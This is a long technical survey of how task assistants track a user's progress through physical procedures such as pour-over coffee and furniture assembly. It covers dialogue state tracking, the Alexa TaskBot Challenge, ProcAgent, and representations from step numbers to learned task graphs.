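# Tracking a user's progress through a multi-step physical task in real time

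## What does tracking a user's progress involve?

Progress tracking in a task assistant means continually estimating what point a person has reached in a multi-step physical job, such as cooking a meal, replacing a hard drive or dressing a wound. The assistant divides the job into steps, each small enough to give as one instruction. The task state is the assistant's record of what the user did, what counts as complete and what remains. The tracker is the part of the software that estimates and updates the task state from speech, video or other sensor data while the user works.

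Plenty of people cook from a printed recipe, which doesn't track their progress. The argument for tracking it is that people who need help are often badly placed to ask for it. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of assistants that work from a head-mounted camera, points out that novices often don't know enough to ask a useful question, and that people who don't notice a mistake won't ask about it. The survey also says that catching an error five seconds late has little practical value. A five-second limit is probably too strict for making coffee and too lax for a hot pan, but it gives an idea of the time scale.

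### The guidance loop

The assistant gives an instruction, then watches or listens. It uses what it sees or hears to decide whether the step is done, wrong or unfinished, and updates the task state to match. Then it speaks or stays silent, and the cycle starts again.

*GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this loop into a test built on 2,458 videos of cooking, fitness exercises and other tasks. At each moment, the model receives only the last 60 seconds of video and the text of everything it has told the user so far. It can reply "Silent", give the next instruction, confirm that the user has finished the current action, or correct an error by naming the mistake and how to fix it.

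A system that tracks a user's progress should usually stay silent. In *ProcAgent* (2026), a fast component flags a possible change in the task, another checks it against the video, and a model of the task determines whether the change is allowed at that point. If the change passes both checks, the system records the progress silently. If the video and the task model conflict, it leaves the decision to the user.

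Most of the difficulty is in telling whether a step is finished, because a step looks much the same for most of its duration as it does at the end. *FLUID* (2026), which annotates recordings of people receiving guidance, uses separate labels for actions that advance a step and actions that complete it, and a single continuous action can receive both. For example, pouring water over a paper filter counts as progress until the paper is wet through and as completion after that, even though the pouring motion doesn't change.

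A tracker also needs to judge whether a step is finished separately from whether it was done correctly. Bhattacharyya, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?*, say that an assistant needs to give the next instruction, detect that the user has carried it out, and alert the user to mistakes as soon as possible. In the main part of their cooking benchmark, the next instruction follows once the user has attempted the current one, even if the attempt went badly, because mistakes get a separate message. A tracker that records only that a step is finished can't distinguish a correct attempt from an incorrect one.

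### One minute of pour-over coffee

Pour-over coffee is a convenient example, because it is short and the order of its steps matters. Here it has seven:

1. Boil water.
2. Grind the beans.
3. Put the filter in the dripper.
4. Rinse the filter with hot water.
5. Add the grounds.
6. Wet the grounds and wait 30 seconds.
7. Pour the rest of the water.

The task could be divided into more than seven steps. *From Following to Understanding* (2025), a study of instructions shown in a headset, gave its participants 12 steps for the same drink, and *ARTiST* (2024), a study of simplified instructions, gave nine. Both started from the same wikiHow page. With fewer steps, the tracker has fewer endings to detect, but more can go wrong within each step. *BARISTA* (2026), a collection of 185 videos of coffee-making with machines, describes coffee-making as a "compact but expressive" domain, in which the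 goal stays fixed while the tools, order and duration vary. That seems to be why researchers like to study it.

Suppose the user wears a camera and the assistant shows one instruction at a time on a small display. The minute described below starts just after the user rinses the filter.

| Time | What the user does | Steps the assistant counts as complete | Instruction on display |
|---|---|---|---|
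| 0:00 | Puts the kettle down after the rinse | 1–4 | 5, add the grounds |
| 0:10 | Asks to see what comes after that | 1–4 | 6, wet and wait |
| 0:20 | Tips in the grounds, a sleeve blocking the camera | 1–4, perhaps 5 | 6, wet and wait |
| 0:30 | Wets the grounds and starts to wait | 1–5 | 6, wet and wait |
| 0:45 | Says "next" to read ahead | 1–5 | 7, pour the rest |

At the start, all three columns agree. Ten seconds later, the display has moved to a later step, but the coffee grounds are not yet in the filter. The viewing position is the step on display, and the accepted progress is the set of steps that the assistant counts as correctly completed. An assistant that keeps a single number for both would now wrongly conclude that the grounds are in the filter.

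At 0:20 the mismatch is different, because the user has done something that the assistant has no good evidence for. A sensible tracker holds a belief at this point, which is a probability for each possible task state, perhaps 0.6 that the grounds are in and 0.4 that they are not. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) takes a similar approach in words, instructing its assistant to keep a list of completed, current and future subgoals and to retain its uncertainty when the view is ambiguous. In the coffee example, the assistant remains unsure for ten seconds, until the camera shows water landing on something dark.

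When the user says "next" at 0:45, they could be asking to read ahead or reporting that step 6 is over. Fifteen seconds of the wait remain, so here it is a request, but the word alone is not enough to tell.

Accepted progress also leaves out mistakes. If the user had added the grounds before rinsing the filter, that event would belong in a record of actions, which logs everything the user did, but not among the correctly completed steps.

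The user sees only the display and has to guess the rest. *RegulAR* (2026), an augmented-reality assistant, shows its model of the task as a graph of steps, so the user can inspect the system's estimate. Participants reported using the graph to orient themselves before acting and after the state had changed. A user who sees that the assistant has marked the wrong step as done can at least point out the mistake.

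### Four ways to get it wrong

An assistant runs ahead when it treats a step as complete, or gives the next instruction, before the user has finished. For example, it might say "now pour the rest of the water" when the user is only ten seconds into the 30-second wait. A novice will probably obey, which will make the coffee worse.

The assistant can also make the opposite error and fall behind the user. For example, it might still be telling the user to rinse the filter when the grounds are already in the dripper. An experienced user ignores the instruction, but someone who trusts the assistant pours rinse water through the coffee. Requiring more evidence before the assistant moves to the next step makes it run ahead less often but fall behind more often.

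The assistant can also miss a mistake even when it is on the right step at the right moment. For example, a user might forget to grind the coffee and tip whole beans into the filter. The tracker registers that coffee went into the dripper, marks step 5 complete and moves on to the water.

The last failure is mishandling a correction, which is a statement by the user that the assistant's state or last action is wrong, such as "no, I haven't rinsed it yet". The assistant may show step 4 again but still count it as complete, then jump to step 6 the next time it advances. Or it may discard all progress and start over by asking the user to boil water. In both cases the assistant understood the words but changed the wrong part of the task state.

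To say how often an assistant catches mistakes takes two numbers. Suppose that over several brews the users make 10 mistakes, and the assistant raises 8 alarms, of which 4 are right. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, 4/8 = 0.50. Recall is the share of mistakes that the assistant caught, 4/10 = 0.40. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40) = 0.44

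F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An assistant that caught all 10 mistakes by raising 100 alarms would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of these is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18.

All of this depends on what counts as correct. An alarm that comes 20 seconds after the mistake is a success under a generous time limit, but under a strict one it counts as both a false alarm and a missed mistake.

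### What the assistant can perceive, and when it may speak

The simplest assistant responds only to the words "next" and "done". It needs no camera, and it doesn't advance until the user tells it to. But its only information is what the user says. If the user says "done" with whole beans in the filter, it marks step 5 complete. If the user forgets to say anything, it stays on the same step.

A worn camera supplies egocentric video, which shows roughly what the user sees. The assistant can then, in principle, notice the beans, but the view may be poor. In *SigmaCollab*, Bohus, Andrist and colleagues (2025) recorded 85 sessions with SIGMA, a research assistant that runs on a headset. They found that the headset's colour camera pointed too high and often missed important parts of the workspace, so they used one of its grayscale cameras instead.

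SIGMA has a camera but relies on what the user says to track progress. It reads out one sub-step at a time and moves when the user says "next step" or "previous step". If it detects neither phrase, it sends a language model the user's words, the recent dialogue and one image. The model then classifies what the user said as a question, a request to move on, a more complicated navigation command, or self-talk, which was common among participants. The image only helps the model interpret the user's words.

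Some assistants track progress without a camera or a spoken "done". *Proactive Conversational Assistant for a Procedural Manual Task* (2026) describes one that recognises activities from sound and motion sensors and counts them. After six screws in a furniture task, its step-tracking component infers that two long frame pieces are in place and suggests the next instruction. In cooking, it can start a timer and prompt the language model when the time is up, which would suit the wait in step 6. Counting gives little evidence of whether the screws went into the right holes.

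Either the user or the system can start an exchange. A turn-based model gives reactive guidance, meaning that it answers when the user asks. In a typical case from *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, the user sends a photograph of an omelette, asks whether it is ready, and learns that the eggs are still runny. This works as long as the user thinks to ask and the photograph contains the answer. In one example from *Show and Guide* (2024), whose model picks the next recipe step from the dialogue and the user's pictures, the model went back a step to the garlic and spices when it should have moved on to adding the shrimp. Bohus and colleagues call the pattern of one question and one answer "ping-pong", and write that most systems still follow it.

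A streaming model receives video continuously and chooses when to respond, so it can give proactive guidance, meaning guidance the user hasn't asked for. *Proactive Assistant Dialogue Generation from Streaming Egocentric Videos* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2025) treats this as a decision at every frame about whether to produce a message or stay silent. At two frames a second, a half-hour task involves 3,600 such decisions, and silence is correct for nearly all of them. Unlike a turn-based model, which cannot interrupt, a streaming model can warn the user about the whole beans before the water goes in, but it can also interrupt at the wrong moment.

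### Origins

The problem predates camera-based tracking. In the 1970s Barbara Grosz, then at the Stanford Research Institute, collected dialogues in which an expert guided an apprentice through work on an air compressor. As Grosz recalled in *Smart Enough to Talk With Us?* (2018), the two typed to each other from separate rooms, a camera could send still pictures on request, and the apprentice believed the expert was a computer. Grosz found that the structure of such a dialogue mirrors the structure of the task. In one transcript, which Grosz printed in *Focusing in Dialog* (1978), the expert asks the apprentice to loosen two setscrews on the flywheel. The apprentice types "OK", then reports that she can find only one. The expert twice tells her where to look, but this doesn't help because she has mistaken the motor pulley for the flywheel. Grosz observed that such mismatches often go unnoticed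 until they cause a fairly serious problem. A few years later, Ann Robinson's *Determining Verb Phrase Referents in Dialogs* (1981) described TDUS, a program that played the expert. It kept a record of assembly progress and assumed a goal was achieved when the apprentice said "I'm done" or "OK", or started a new action. That inference can be risky, since the apprentice in the flywheel transcript typed "OK" before she had found both screws.

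Later assistants worked by voice alone, among them Clarissa, which NASA researchers built to take astronauts through procedures. Large language models made a step-by-step recipe guide easy to improvise. The one in *Socratic Models* (2022) is largely a prompt telling the model to give the next step whenever the user asks for it. Camera-based guidance developed over the same period. Zhang and colleagues trace it from fixed rules in the late 1990s to systems that could perceive the work but handled only one kind of task, and then to general models that take in both video and language. Those models needed recordings of people receiving help. One of the main collections, HoloAssist, uses Grosz's arrangement with better equipment. A person wearing a headset does the work while a remote instructor talks them through it (Aggarwal et al., 2026, *From Videos to Conversations*). HoloAssist supplied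 1,671 of the 2,458 videos in *GuideMe*, where Liu and colleagues found that current models give instructions reasonably well but mostly fail to notice the user's mistakes.

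## What does dialogue state tracking offer, and where does it fall short?

An assistant that can only hear has to work out from the user's words how far the task has got. People who build booking and ordering systems have long studied a related problem, dialogue state tracking, which means using the conversation so far to estimate what a user wants. Their methods mostly assume that the conversation contains everything the system needs to know. This assumption is fair when someone is ordering coffee beans but poor when someone is brewing coffee, because they may complete steps without mentioning them.

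### Slots, values and beliefs

A classic tracker stores the user's request as a set of named slots, each of which takes a value. For an order of coffee beans, the slots might be origin, roast, grind, bag size and delivery day. If the user asks for Ethiopian beans ground for a filter, the tracker fills in the origin and the grind and leaves the other three empty. It updates the slots after every turn, so if the user later asks for whole beans, that value replaces the old one in the grind slot.

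Speech recognition makes this harder because the recognised words may be wrong. Statistical dialogue systems therefore keep a belief over the possible values. Suppose the recogniser returns "Tuesday" 70% of the time when the user says Tuesday, and 30% of the time when the user says Thursday. If both days were equally likely beforehand, one "Tuesday" puts the belief in Tuesday at 0.70. If the system asks again and gets a second "Tuesday", the belief rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84, assuming the two recognition errors are independent. The system can go ahead or ask for confirmation, depending on how serious a wrong delivery would be.

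The general form of the update is:

new belief(s′) ∝ P(heard | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief(s)

Here s is the state before the turn, s′ is the state after it, and a is the system's last action. The sum carries the old belief forward, allowing for a possible change of state. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the recogniser's output likely. People ordering beans rarely change their minds between turns, so the sum barely changes the belief.

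From 2013, the Dialog State Tracking Challenges gave research groups the same recorded conversations to test their trackers on, starting with calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known dataset since then, with about 10,000 written conversations between people about topics such as hotels, restaurants and trains, labelled with the dialogue state.

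The usual score on such data is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot is right. If a tracker gets each of five slots right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. With ten slots the figure is 60%. Real errors aren't independent, and they also persist, so a wrong delivery day that nobody corrects makes every later turn wrong too.

Errors in the labels lower the score in the same way. MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected release from 2020, changed more than 32% of the state labels. If five labels are each right 95% of the time, even a flawless tracker will score about 77%, so small differences between good trackers don't mean much.

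Older trackers often chose each value from a fixed list, so a new slot needed new training data. Language models reduce this need because they can read the conversation and write the value themselves. *TWIZ-v2* (Ferreira, Tavares et al., 2023) describes a cooking and repair assistant that treats tracking as reading comprehension. A language model writes one question for each slot, and another model looks for the answer in the dialogue. The team used this method for new features while collecting examples, then switched to trackers trained on those examples.

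### When the user does the work

In most dialogue systems, the user supplies information and the system performs the task. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Roll Up Your Sleeves* that users of their assistant, TacoBot, instead do the task themselves while the system informs them.

As a result, the state changes while nobody is speaking. Between one "next" and another, the user grinds the beans, spills a few and lets the water cool. A tracker that updates only after each turn misses these changes. The sum in the formula above must now account for them. After 40 seconds of silence, the assistant should assign a higher probability to the grinding being over than it did after five, even though it has heard nothing new.

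The user also can't undo some physical steps. When ordering beans, the user can correct a wrong slot value with one more sentence until the shop sends them, but when brewing coffee, the user can't undo wetting the grounds. An assistant should therefore ask for confirmation mainly before steps that can't be undone, even when it is fairly confident, and accept more uncertainty elsewhere.

Silence is also hard to interpret. On a booking line, a long silence usually means that the caller is thinking or has gone, but in a kitchen it may mean that the user is grinding beans or that the grinder has jammed. Amazon had to deal with long silences when it adapted its voice assistant, Alexa, for the TaskBot Challenge, a contest for assistants that guide people through cooking and home improvement. Gottardi, Ipek and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, Let's Work Together*, explain that contestants could close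 the microphone after an instruction so that the user didn't have to answer at once. The screen stayed on for 60 seconds by default, and teams could extend this to up to 30 minutes. Users could also stop and, within seven days, resume the task at the step where they left off. This suits a home improvement job interrupted by a trip to the hardware store, but it suits pour-over coffee less well because the water will have cooled.

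Joint goal accuracy doesn't transfer well either, because it misses errors that occur between turns. Suppose each of the seven coffee steps has a slot with the value "done" or "not done", and the tracker is scored at every turn. If the user speaks only at the start and end of the 30-second wait, a tracker that marks the wait complete after ten seconds is right at both turns and gets full marks, despite being 20 seconds early.

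Like a dialogue state tracker, a task tracker can keep an explicit state, attach a probability to it and ask the user when the probability is too low. *Advancing conversational task assistance*, Agichtein, Johnston and colleagues' account of the second TaskBot Challenge, describes a team from Pittsburgh whose assistant compared each utterance with its model of the conversation and asked a clarifying question when it was unsure how they fitted together. In the coffee example, asking "Have you added the grounds yet?" would resolve a 0.6 to 0.4 split between two possible states in one exchange. But the question interrupts the user, and it wouldn't help with a mistake the user hasn't noticed.

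### Conversations that follow a recipe

Some dialogue datasets come closer to physical tasks, because one speaker guides the other through a written procedure. CookDial has 260 conversations about recipes. The recipes average 8.4 steps, and nearly every step is a single short sentence. *Wizard of Tasks* (Choi, Kuzi and colleagues, 2022) covers home improvement as well as cooking. It has 549 conversations, written by crowd workers who didn't have to wait for each other's replies. That makes the data cheaper to collect, but it means the gap between two messages doesn't show how long a step takes.

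Fischer, Mackie and colleagues (2024) found in *GRILLBot In Practice* that the workers playing the teacher in Wizard of Tasks often left out details the user needed and sometimes gave wrong answers. They judged the original answers unusable for evaluation, so they marked the correct passages in the instructions. On the resulting test, none of their models did well on questions about moving through the task, such as what comes after installing a fill tube, or on requests to repeat something.

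*Improved Instruction Ordering in Recipe-Grounded Conversation* (Le, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct study of order in such conversations. The researchers collected 267 conversations in which one crowd worker had a recipe and guided another, who could see only the name of the dish. In a trial run, the workers playing the user kept sending "What is next?" to speed up the conversation, so the researchers paid more for questions and answers. The recipes have only 3.9 steps on average, but each step contains about six sentences.

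The researchers then trained GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, to act as the guide. They reviewed 131 of its responses from 10 conversations and found that 22.9% gave instructions out of order, the most common kind of error. They suspected that the model failed to identify the user's intent or track the current step, so they tried giving it both pieces of information.

They tracked the current step by comparing the guide's latest message with every step of the recipe and choosing the one that shared the most words with it. If nothing matched, they kept the previous step. This method found the right step 79% of the time on the test set, about as often as a comparison based on sentence meaning. They used the result to shorten the recipe given to GPT-J, keeping either everything from the current step onwards or only the current step and its neighbours. Separately, they added a sentence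 describing the user's intent, such as asking for the next instruction. They also tested the version of ChatGPT available around the start of 2023.

| Model and what it received | Out of order | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, whole recipe | 22.9% | 49.6% |
| GPT-J, whole recipe and intent | 18.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-J, current step onwards | 20.6% | 55.7% |
| GPT-J, current step and neighbours | 23.7% | 56.4% |
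| GPT-J, current step, neighbours and intent | 22.9% | 54.2% |
| ChatGPT, whole recipe | 6.1% | 89.3% |

Every addition raised the share of correct responses, but the data aren't enough to establish that tracking the step fixes the order. The best version of GPT-J made 24 ordering errors, compared with 30 for the plain version, and the annotators agreed only moderately on how to classify errors. Using a better language model helped far more than tracking the step did.

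ChatGPT gave an instruction out of order in 6.1% of its responses, and each conversation had about 13 responses. If the errors were independent, 1 − 0.939¹³ = 56% of conversations would contain at least one. The test also used teacher forcing, meaning the model received the correct history at each point instead of the history its own outputs would have produced. A wrong instruction therefore couldn't cause later errors. Some errors occurred where one recipe step contained several smaller ones, so it matters how finely the author divides the task.

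A more basic limit is that Le and colleagues define the state as the last step the guide gave as an instruction. In the coffee example, this is close to the viewing position and does not measure accepted progress, so a tracker could score 100% while the user's dripper is still empty.

The same study gives a rough measure of how much booking data helps a cooking assistant. The researchers trained a model to recognise 19 kinds of user intent. With 128 labelled examples from their own conversations, it reached an F1 of 0.32. Training it first on MultiWOZ, which includes conversations about hotels and trains, raised the F1 to 0.65. But with no examples from the researchers' conversations, a model trained on MultiWOZ scored 0.14, and one trained on CookDial scored 0.72.

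Ferreira and colleagues dealt with step order more directly. Their software keeps the step number and gives it to the language model along with the recipe, so the model doesn't have to infer it. On requests such as "next" or "repeat", a model with 7 billion parameters then scored 98 out of 100 on METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference text. A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 64. The test used generated dialogues, and the right reply was usually the text of a recipe step, so a model could do well by copying.

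These models are all several generations old, and the *GuideMe* results suggest that giving the right instruction is now the easier part of the problem.

### The TaskBot Challenge

The TaskBot Challenge was the largest public trial of assistants that track a task without seeing it. Amazon ran it twice, with finals in 2022 and 2023 and ten university teams each time. Anyone in the United States with an Alexa device could say "let's work together" to reach one of the bots. The bots learned about the user's progress only from speech and, on devices with a screen, from taps on buttons.

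Most teams built their bots around a state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. In the first year they had little choice, because there was no data on how people would talk to such a bot. TacoBot moved from searching for a task to preparing it and then to carrying it out, with a separate state for every step. TWIZ, from NOVA University in Lisbon, had a similar main path, plus side paths for questions and small talk, and it stored the point to return to afterwards.

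The University of Glasgow's GRILLBot kept the task in a structure called a TaskGraph. Gemmell, Mackie and colleagues (2022), in *GRILLBot*, contrast their method of handling the user's words with slot filling. A small language model turns the conversation into a command that the software can run, such as *next()*, *step_select(3)* or a timer with the length the user asked for. Ordinary code then changes the state. According to the university's *UofG team win $100,000 prize in Amazon Alexa TaskBot Challenge*, GRILLBot won the first contest and came second to TWIZ in the next.

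Users gave the bots middling ratings. In the first contest, the finalists' average rating rose from 2.7 to 3.23 out of 5 over 24 weeks. In the second, it rose from just below 3.0 to just above 3.3, with the best daily averages around 4. Gottardi and colleagues report that 16% of users in the first contest said they had completed their task.

Many of the users who reported finishing a task may not have done it. On average, users spent 5.5 turns of a conversation finding a task and 2.4 carrying it out. Those who reported finishing spent only 5.5 turns on the steps, which Gottardi and colleagues note is fewer than a typical recipe would need. They suspect that many of these users were reading through the instructions to see what was involved. In the second contest, conversations averaged just under five minutes, and Agichtein and colleagues also conclude that people looked over the longer tasks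 without completing them in one session.

User ratings are weak evidence of how well a bot tracks progress. Users who started a task with TWIZ rated it 3.86 on average, compared with 3.30 for those who didn't, but people who already like a bot are presumably more willing to start a task with it. Ratings also depend on how entertaining the bot is. When Amazon added fun facts to its own test bot, the average rating rose by about 40%, though the bot had no more information about the user's progress than before.

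The live finals in 2023 came closer to a real test because judges and helpers made guacamole and folded origami with the bots, which had to cope with pauses and mistakes. Agichtein and colleagues describe these conversations as deeper and more demanding than ones in which people only talked about a task. But there were just a handful of these sessions, compared with a very large number of short ones from the public.

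The teams learned more from the contest about dividing the work between rules and language models. Fischer and colleagues compared models for turning the user's words into commands. A small model chose the right command 84% of the time and took 0.01 seconds. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, was right 88% of the time but took 1.22 seconds. That was too slow for GRILLBot, which needed the command within 0.2 seconds because every turn depended on it.

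The larger model also broke the required format more often. The software couldn't run about 12% of its outputs, compared with 1% of the small model's. Once, when a user who had just heard step 1 asked for "the step after", Llama 2 produced a command with "unknown" in place of the step number, and the bot stayed where it was. This failure is fairly harmless because the user can ask again, but a valid command for the wrong step would be harder to notice.

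When the team started using a larger language model to answer open questions, the average response time rose from 0.89 to 1.66 seconds, and 19% of answers hit the two-second limit, so users got a stock reply instead. Ratings of conversations that included questions still rose by 30%. The team compared the weeks before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed.

Other teams made similar compromises. Two tried language models for recognising the user's intent but went back to fixed rules for the public version. Two others, including TWIZ, trained language models to run whole stretches of the conversation. The delays were due to the hardware and models of 2023, and Fischer and colleagues expected the balance to shift towards language models as they became faster. Storing the step number in ordinary code would still be useful with faster models, because code won't lose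 the number halfway through a long conversation.

None of this settles what an ambiguous "next" means. TWIZ always treated "next", "yes" and "sure" as requests for the next step. *Open Assistant Toolkit* (Fischer, Rossetto and colleagues, 2024) makes the software behind GRILLBot available to others. Its developers hoped to add smart glasses or better cameras so that future assistants could "look over your shoulder".

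## How can the state of a physical task be represented?

The TaskBots received only words and taps, so most of them needed to store little more than a step number and a place in the conversation. An assistant with a camera can learn much more, such as which steps the user has skipped, what is on the counter and how clear the evidence is. How much of this it can use depends on how it stores the task state. Representations range from a single number to free text in a language model's context, and many systems combine several.

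Suppose the user has boiled the water, put the filter in the dripper and rinsed it, and is only now grinding the beans, which is step 2 of the recipe.

| Representation | What it holds while the user grinds the beans |
|---|---|
| Step number | Step 2 |
| Checklist | Steps 1, 3 and 4 done; 2, 5, 6 and 7 not done |
| Finite-state machine | The state "filter rinsed, beans not ground", with the events that can follow it |
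| Task graph | The same completed steps as the checklist, with a rule that step 5 must wait for step 2 |
| Belief | 0.8 that the user is still grinding, 0.2 that the grinding is finished |
| Object description | Water hot, filter in the dripper and wet, beans partly ground |
| Free text | The conversation so far, recent video and perhaps a note such as "filter rinsed, now grinding" |

### Step numbers and checklists

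A step number takes no work to author, because any numbered recipe supplies it. The assistant increases the number by one when the user says "next" or when a detector signals that the step is over. Using a step number assumes that every earlier step is done and no later step is.

That assumption fails for this user. Once the water has boiled, the assistant waits for step 2, so it wrongly treats the filter and the rinse as mistakes, though doing them early doesn't harm the coffee. When the user grinds the beans, the assistant moves to step 3 and asks for a filter that is already in the dripper.

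A checklist stores a separate yes or no for each step. It takes no more work to author than a step number, and the assistant can tick the boxes in any order or untick one after a correction. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes Satori, a headset assistant that works roughly this way. Satori gets its checkpoints from a plan of the task. When it detects that a step is complete, it asks the user to confirm by voice or by pinching their fingers before it continues.

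A checklist has no rules about order. A checklist with seven boxes allows 2⁷ = 128 combinations, including one in which the user has poured the last of the water and done nothing else. If a detector mistakes the rinse for the final pour, nothing in the checklist shows that the result is impossible.

### Finite-state machines and ProcAgent

Most of the TaskBots used a finite-state machine, which, unlike a checklist, can enforce an order. It can reject any event that the current state doesn't allow, such as a final pour while the dripper is still empty. But developers have to write out the states, and there can be many of them. Three steps that the user can do in any order need eight states, one for each combination of done and not done, and ten such steps need 1,024.

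*ProcAgent* guides people through assembling IKEA furniture and uses counters to keep its list of states short. A table has four identical legs, and a state machine with a separate path for each order of attaching them would need 4! = 24 paths. ProcAgent instead has a single phase for the legs, with one counter for legs picked up and another for legs screwed in. Each event has a guard, a condition on the counters that must hold before ProcAgent accepts the event. For example, it accepts turning the table over only after the user has attached all four legs.

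An event has to pass several checks before it changes the state. A small image model, the proposer, labels each video frame. Only about 65% of its labels are right, so ProcAgent takes a majority vote over recent frames and treats the winner as a candidate event. The finite-state model discards candidates that match the current state or can't follow from it. For the rest, a larger vision-language model, the verifier, uses three frames to check whether the event is happening. If the verifier confirms the event, the finite-state model checks the guard and updates the counters.

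The verifier and the guard catch different errors. If the user turns the table over after attaching one leg, the verifier confirms the event because the video shows it, but the guard fails. If a hand only seems to be screwing in a leg, the guard may pass, and the verifier has to detect that nothing is happening. When the two disagree, ProcAgent asks the user. If the user says there is no problem, ProcAgent keeps the old state and doesn't block further work.

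ProcAgent was tested on 15 recorded assemblies. State accuracy is the share of candidate events whose final label was correct. Sequence adherence is the share of events that the system correctly judged legal or illegal, among those that reached the update decision.

| Version of ProcAgent | State accuracy | Sequence adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer only | 87.9% | 42.9% |
| Proposer and verifier | 82.6% | 47.1% |
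| Proposer, verifier and finite-state model | 86.0% | 39.4% |
| Everything except user confirmation | 85.5% | 39.4% |
| Full system | 83.7% | 72.8% |

Adding the finite-state model, which enforces the order of steps, lowered adherence from 47.1% to 39.4%. The team attributes the drop to strict guards that rejected valid steps when the video was ambiguous. Counting probably makes this worse, because if the tracker misses one table leg, the counter stops at three and turning the finished table over looks like a mistake. However, the results varied by about 30 percentage points between sessions, so the drop could be chance.

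Asking the user brought the only large improvement, but this result is a best case. The recordings had no live user, so the team wrote a program to give the answers, and it intervened only when the system made an error about the order. Real users would also get unnecessary questions and would sometimes answer wrongly. The people in the recordings made no ordering mistakes, so the test mainly measures whether ProcAgent accepts correct work.

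The finite-state model discarded impossible candidates early, which cut processing time to 44% of what the version with only the proposer and verifier took. When the team ran the verifier on every frame, a three-minute assembly took about 100 minutes to process.

Ten people then used ProcAgent to build a table without a manual. All of them found its feedback clear and easy to act on. The study had no comparison condition and reports only their ratings, so it doesn't show whether ProcAgent reduced mistakes. ProcAgent can't undo a step it has accepted, and it assumes the user does one thing at a time.

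Setting it up for a new piece of furniture requires a set of demonstration videos. One language model extracts the steps from the videos, another checks the result, and a script converts the step counts and dependencies into counters and guards.

### Task graphs

A task graph stores only which steps must come before which, so the author doesn't have to list the states. The coffee task needs six dependencies:

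```
1 Boil water ------+
                   +--> 4 Rinse filter ---+
3 Place filter ----+                      |

+--> 5 Add grounds --> 6 Wet and wait --> 7 Pour the rest
2 Grind beans ----------------------------+
```

The assistant keeps this graph together with the set of completed steps. A step is legal if the user hasn't done it yet and has completed every step that leads into it. The user who grinds the beans late now passes every check, because grinding has no prerequisites and the rinse requires only boiling the water and placing the filter. If the user instead tipped the grounds into a dry filter, step 5 would fail because step 4 is missing, and the assistant would be right to object.

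These six dependencies allow eight complete orders. Of the 128 possible checklist combinations, only 13 can occur if the user follows the graph.

Some tasks also offer alternatives. *ProAct* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that help people without waiting for instructions, distinguishes AND steps, which need all their prerequisites, from OR steps, which need at least one. With an OR step, the coffee graph could allow either freshly ground beans or ground coffee from a bag.

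GRILLBot's TaskGraph, described by Gemmell and colleagues, represents more than steps. It has separate nodes for the tools and ingredients a step requires, for extra information such as tips, and for actions the assistant takes itself. A condition node holds a yes-or-no question, and the answer determines which instructions come next. For coffee, the assistant could ask "Are your beans already ground?" and skip step 2 if the user says yes. A condition can also trigger an action, such as starting a timer.

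A basic task graph can't express how long a step should take or how well the user did it. The link from step 6 to step 7 means that the wait comes first, but the system has to store its 30-second length elsewhere. The graph also can't contain loops, so an instruction such as "stir and taste until it's sweet enough" needs a counter or a separate rule.

A graph takes more work to create than a numbered list. GRILLBot's software collects recipes from the web and automatically links ingredients and tools to steps. People can add more complex structure in a drawing tool. For ProAct's 75 tasks, GPT-4o proposed dependencies one at a time and software checked for loops and dead ends, but people still reviewed every graph.

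*RegulAR* shows its graph to the user, but participants still sometimes left decisions to the assistant, especially in unfamiliar situations. A wrong graph could therefore mislead people who would otherwise have trusted their own judgement.

### Learning a graph from recordings

A program can also infer the dependencies from the orders in which people do the steps. If some users grind before boiling and others boil before grinding, neither step requires the other. *Differentiable Task Graph Learning* (2024) introduced a way to learn dependencies by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of numbers also used to train neural networks. Seminara, Farinella and Furnari (2025) extended the method and tested it on more data in *Task Graph Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Procedural Activity Understanding in Egocentric Videos*.

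The method gives every pair of steps a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly one depends on the other. Each step's weights add up to 1, and a step with no prerequisites depends on a "start" marker. The probability that a given step comes next is:

P(step i is next) = (step i's weights on completed steps) / (the same total, summed over all unfinished steps)

Suppose the rinse has a weight of 0.5 on boiling the water and 0.5 on placing the filter. After the user has done both, the rinse and grinding each have a total of 1 and every later step has 0, so the rinse and grinding each have a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded orders as probable as possible.

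The weights can give some probability to a step that isn't possible yet. If the user has only boiled the water, the totals are 1 for grinding, 1 for the filter and 0.5 for the rinse. The rinse then gets a probability of 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2, although the filter isn't in place yet. The method therefore ends by deleting low weights, loops and redundant links, which leaves an ordinary task graph.

Seminara and colleagues compared the learned links with reference graphs on three sets of recordings and got F1 scores of 0.88, 0.91 and 0.72. Llama 3.1, a large language model from 2024, scored between 0.51 and 0.59 when given only the step names. Newer models may do better.

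The two higher scores come from easier tests. The people in those recordings followed step orders that the researchers had generated from the reference graphs, so the data contained the right answer. For the third set, ten annotators decided which steps depend on which without seeing the videos. Recordings also don't show whether people follow an order out of habit or because the task requires it. If everyone in the videos grinds the beans before boiling the water, the method may learn a rule that doesn't exist, and the assistant will then flag a harmless change of order as a mistake.

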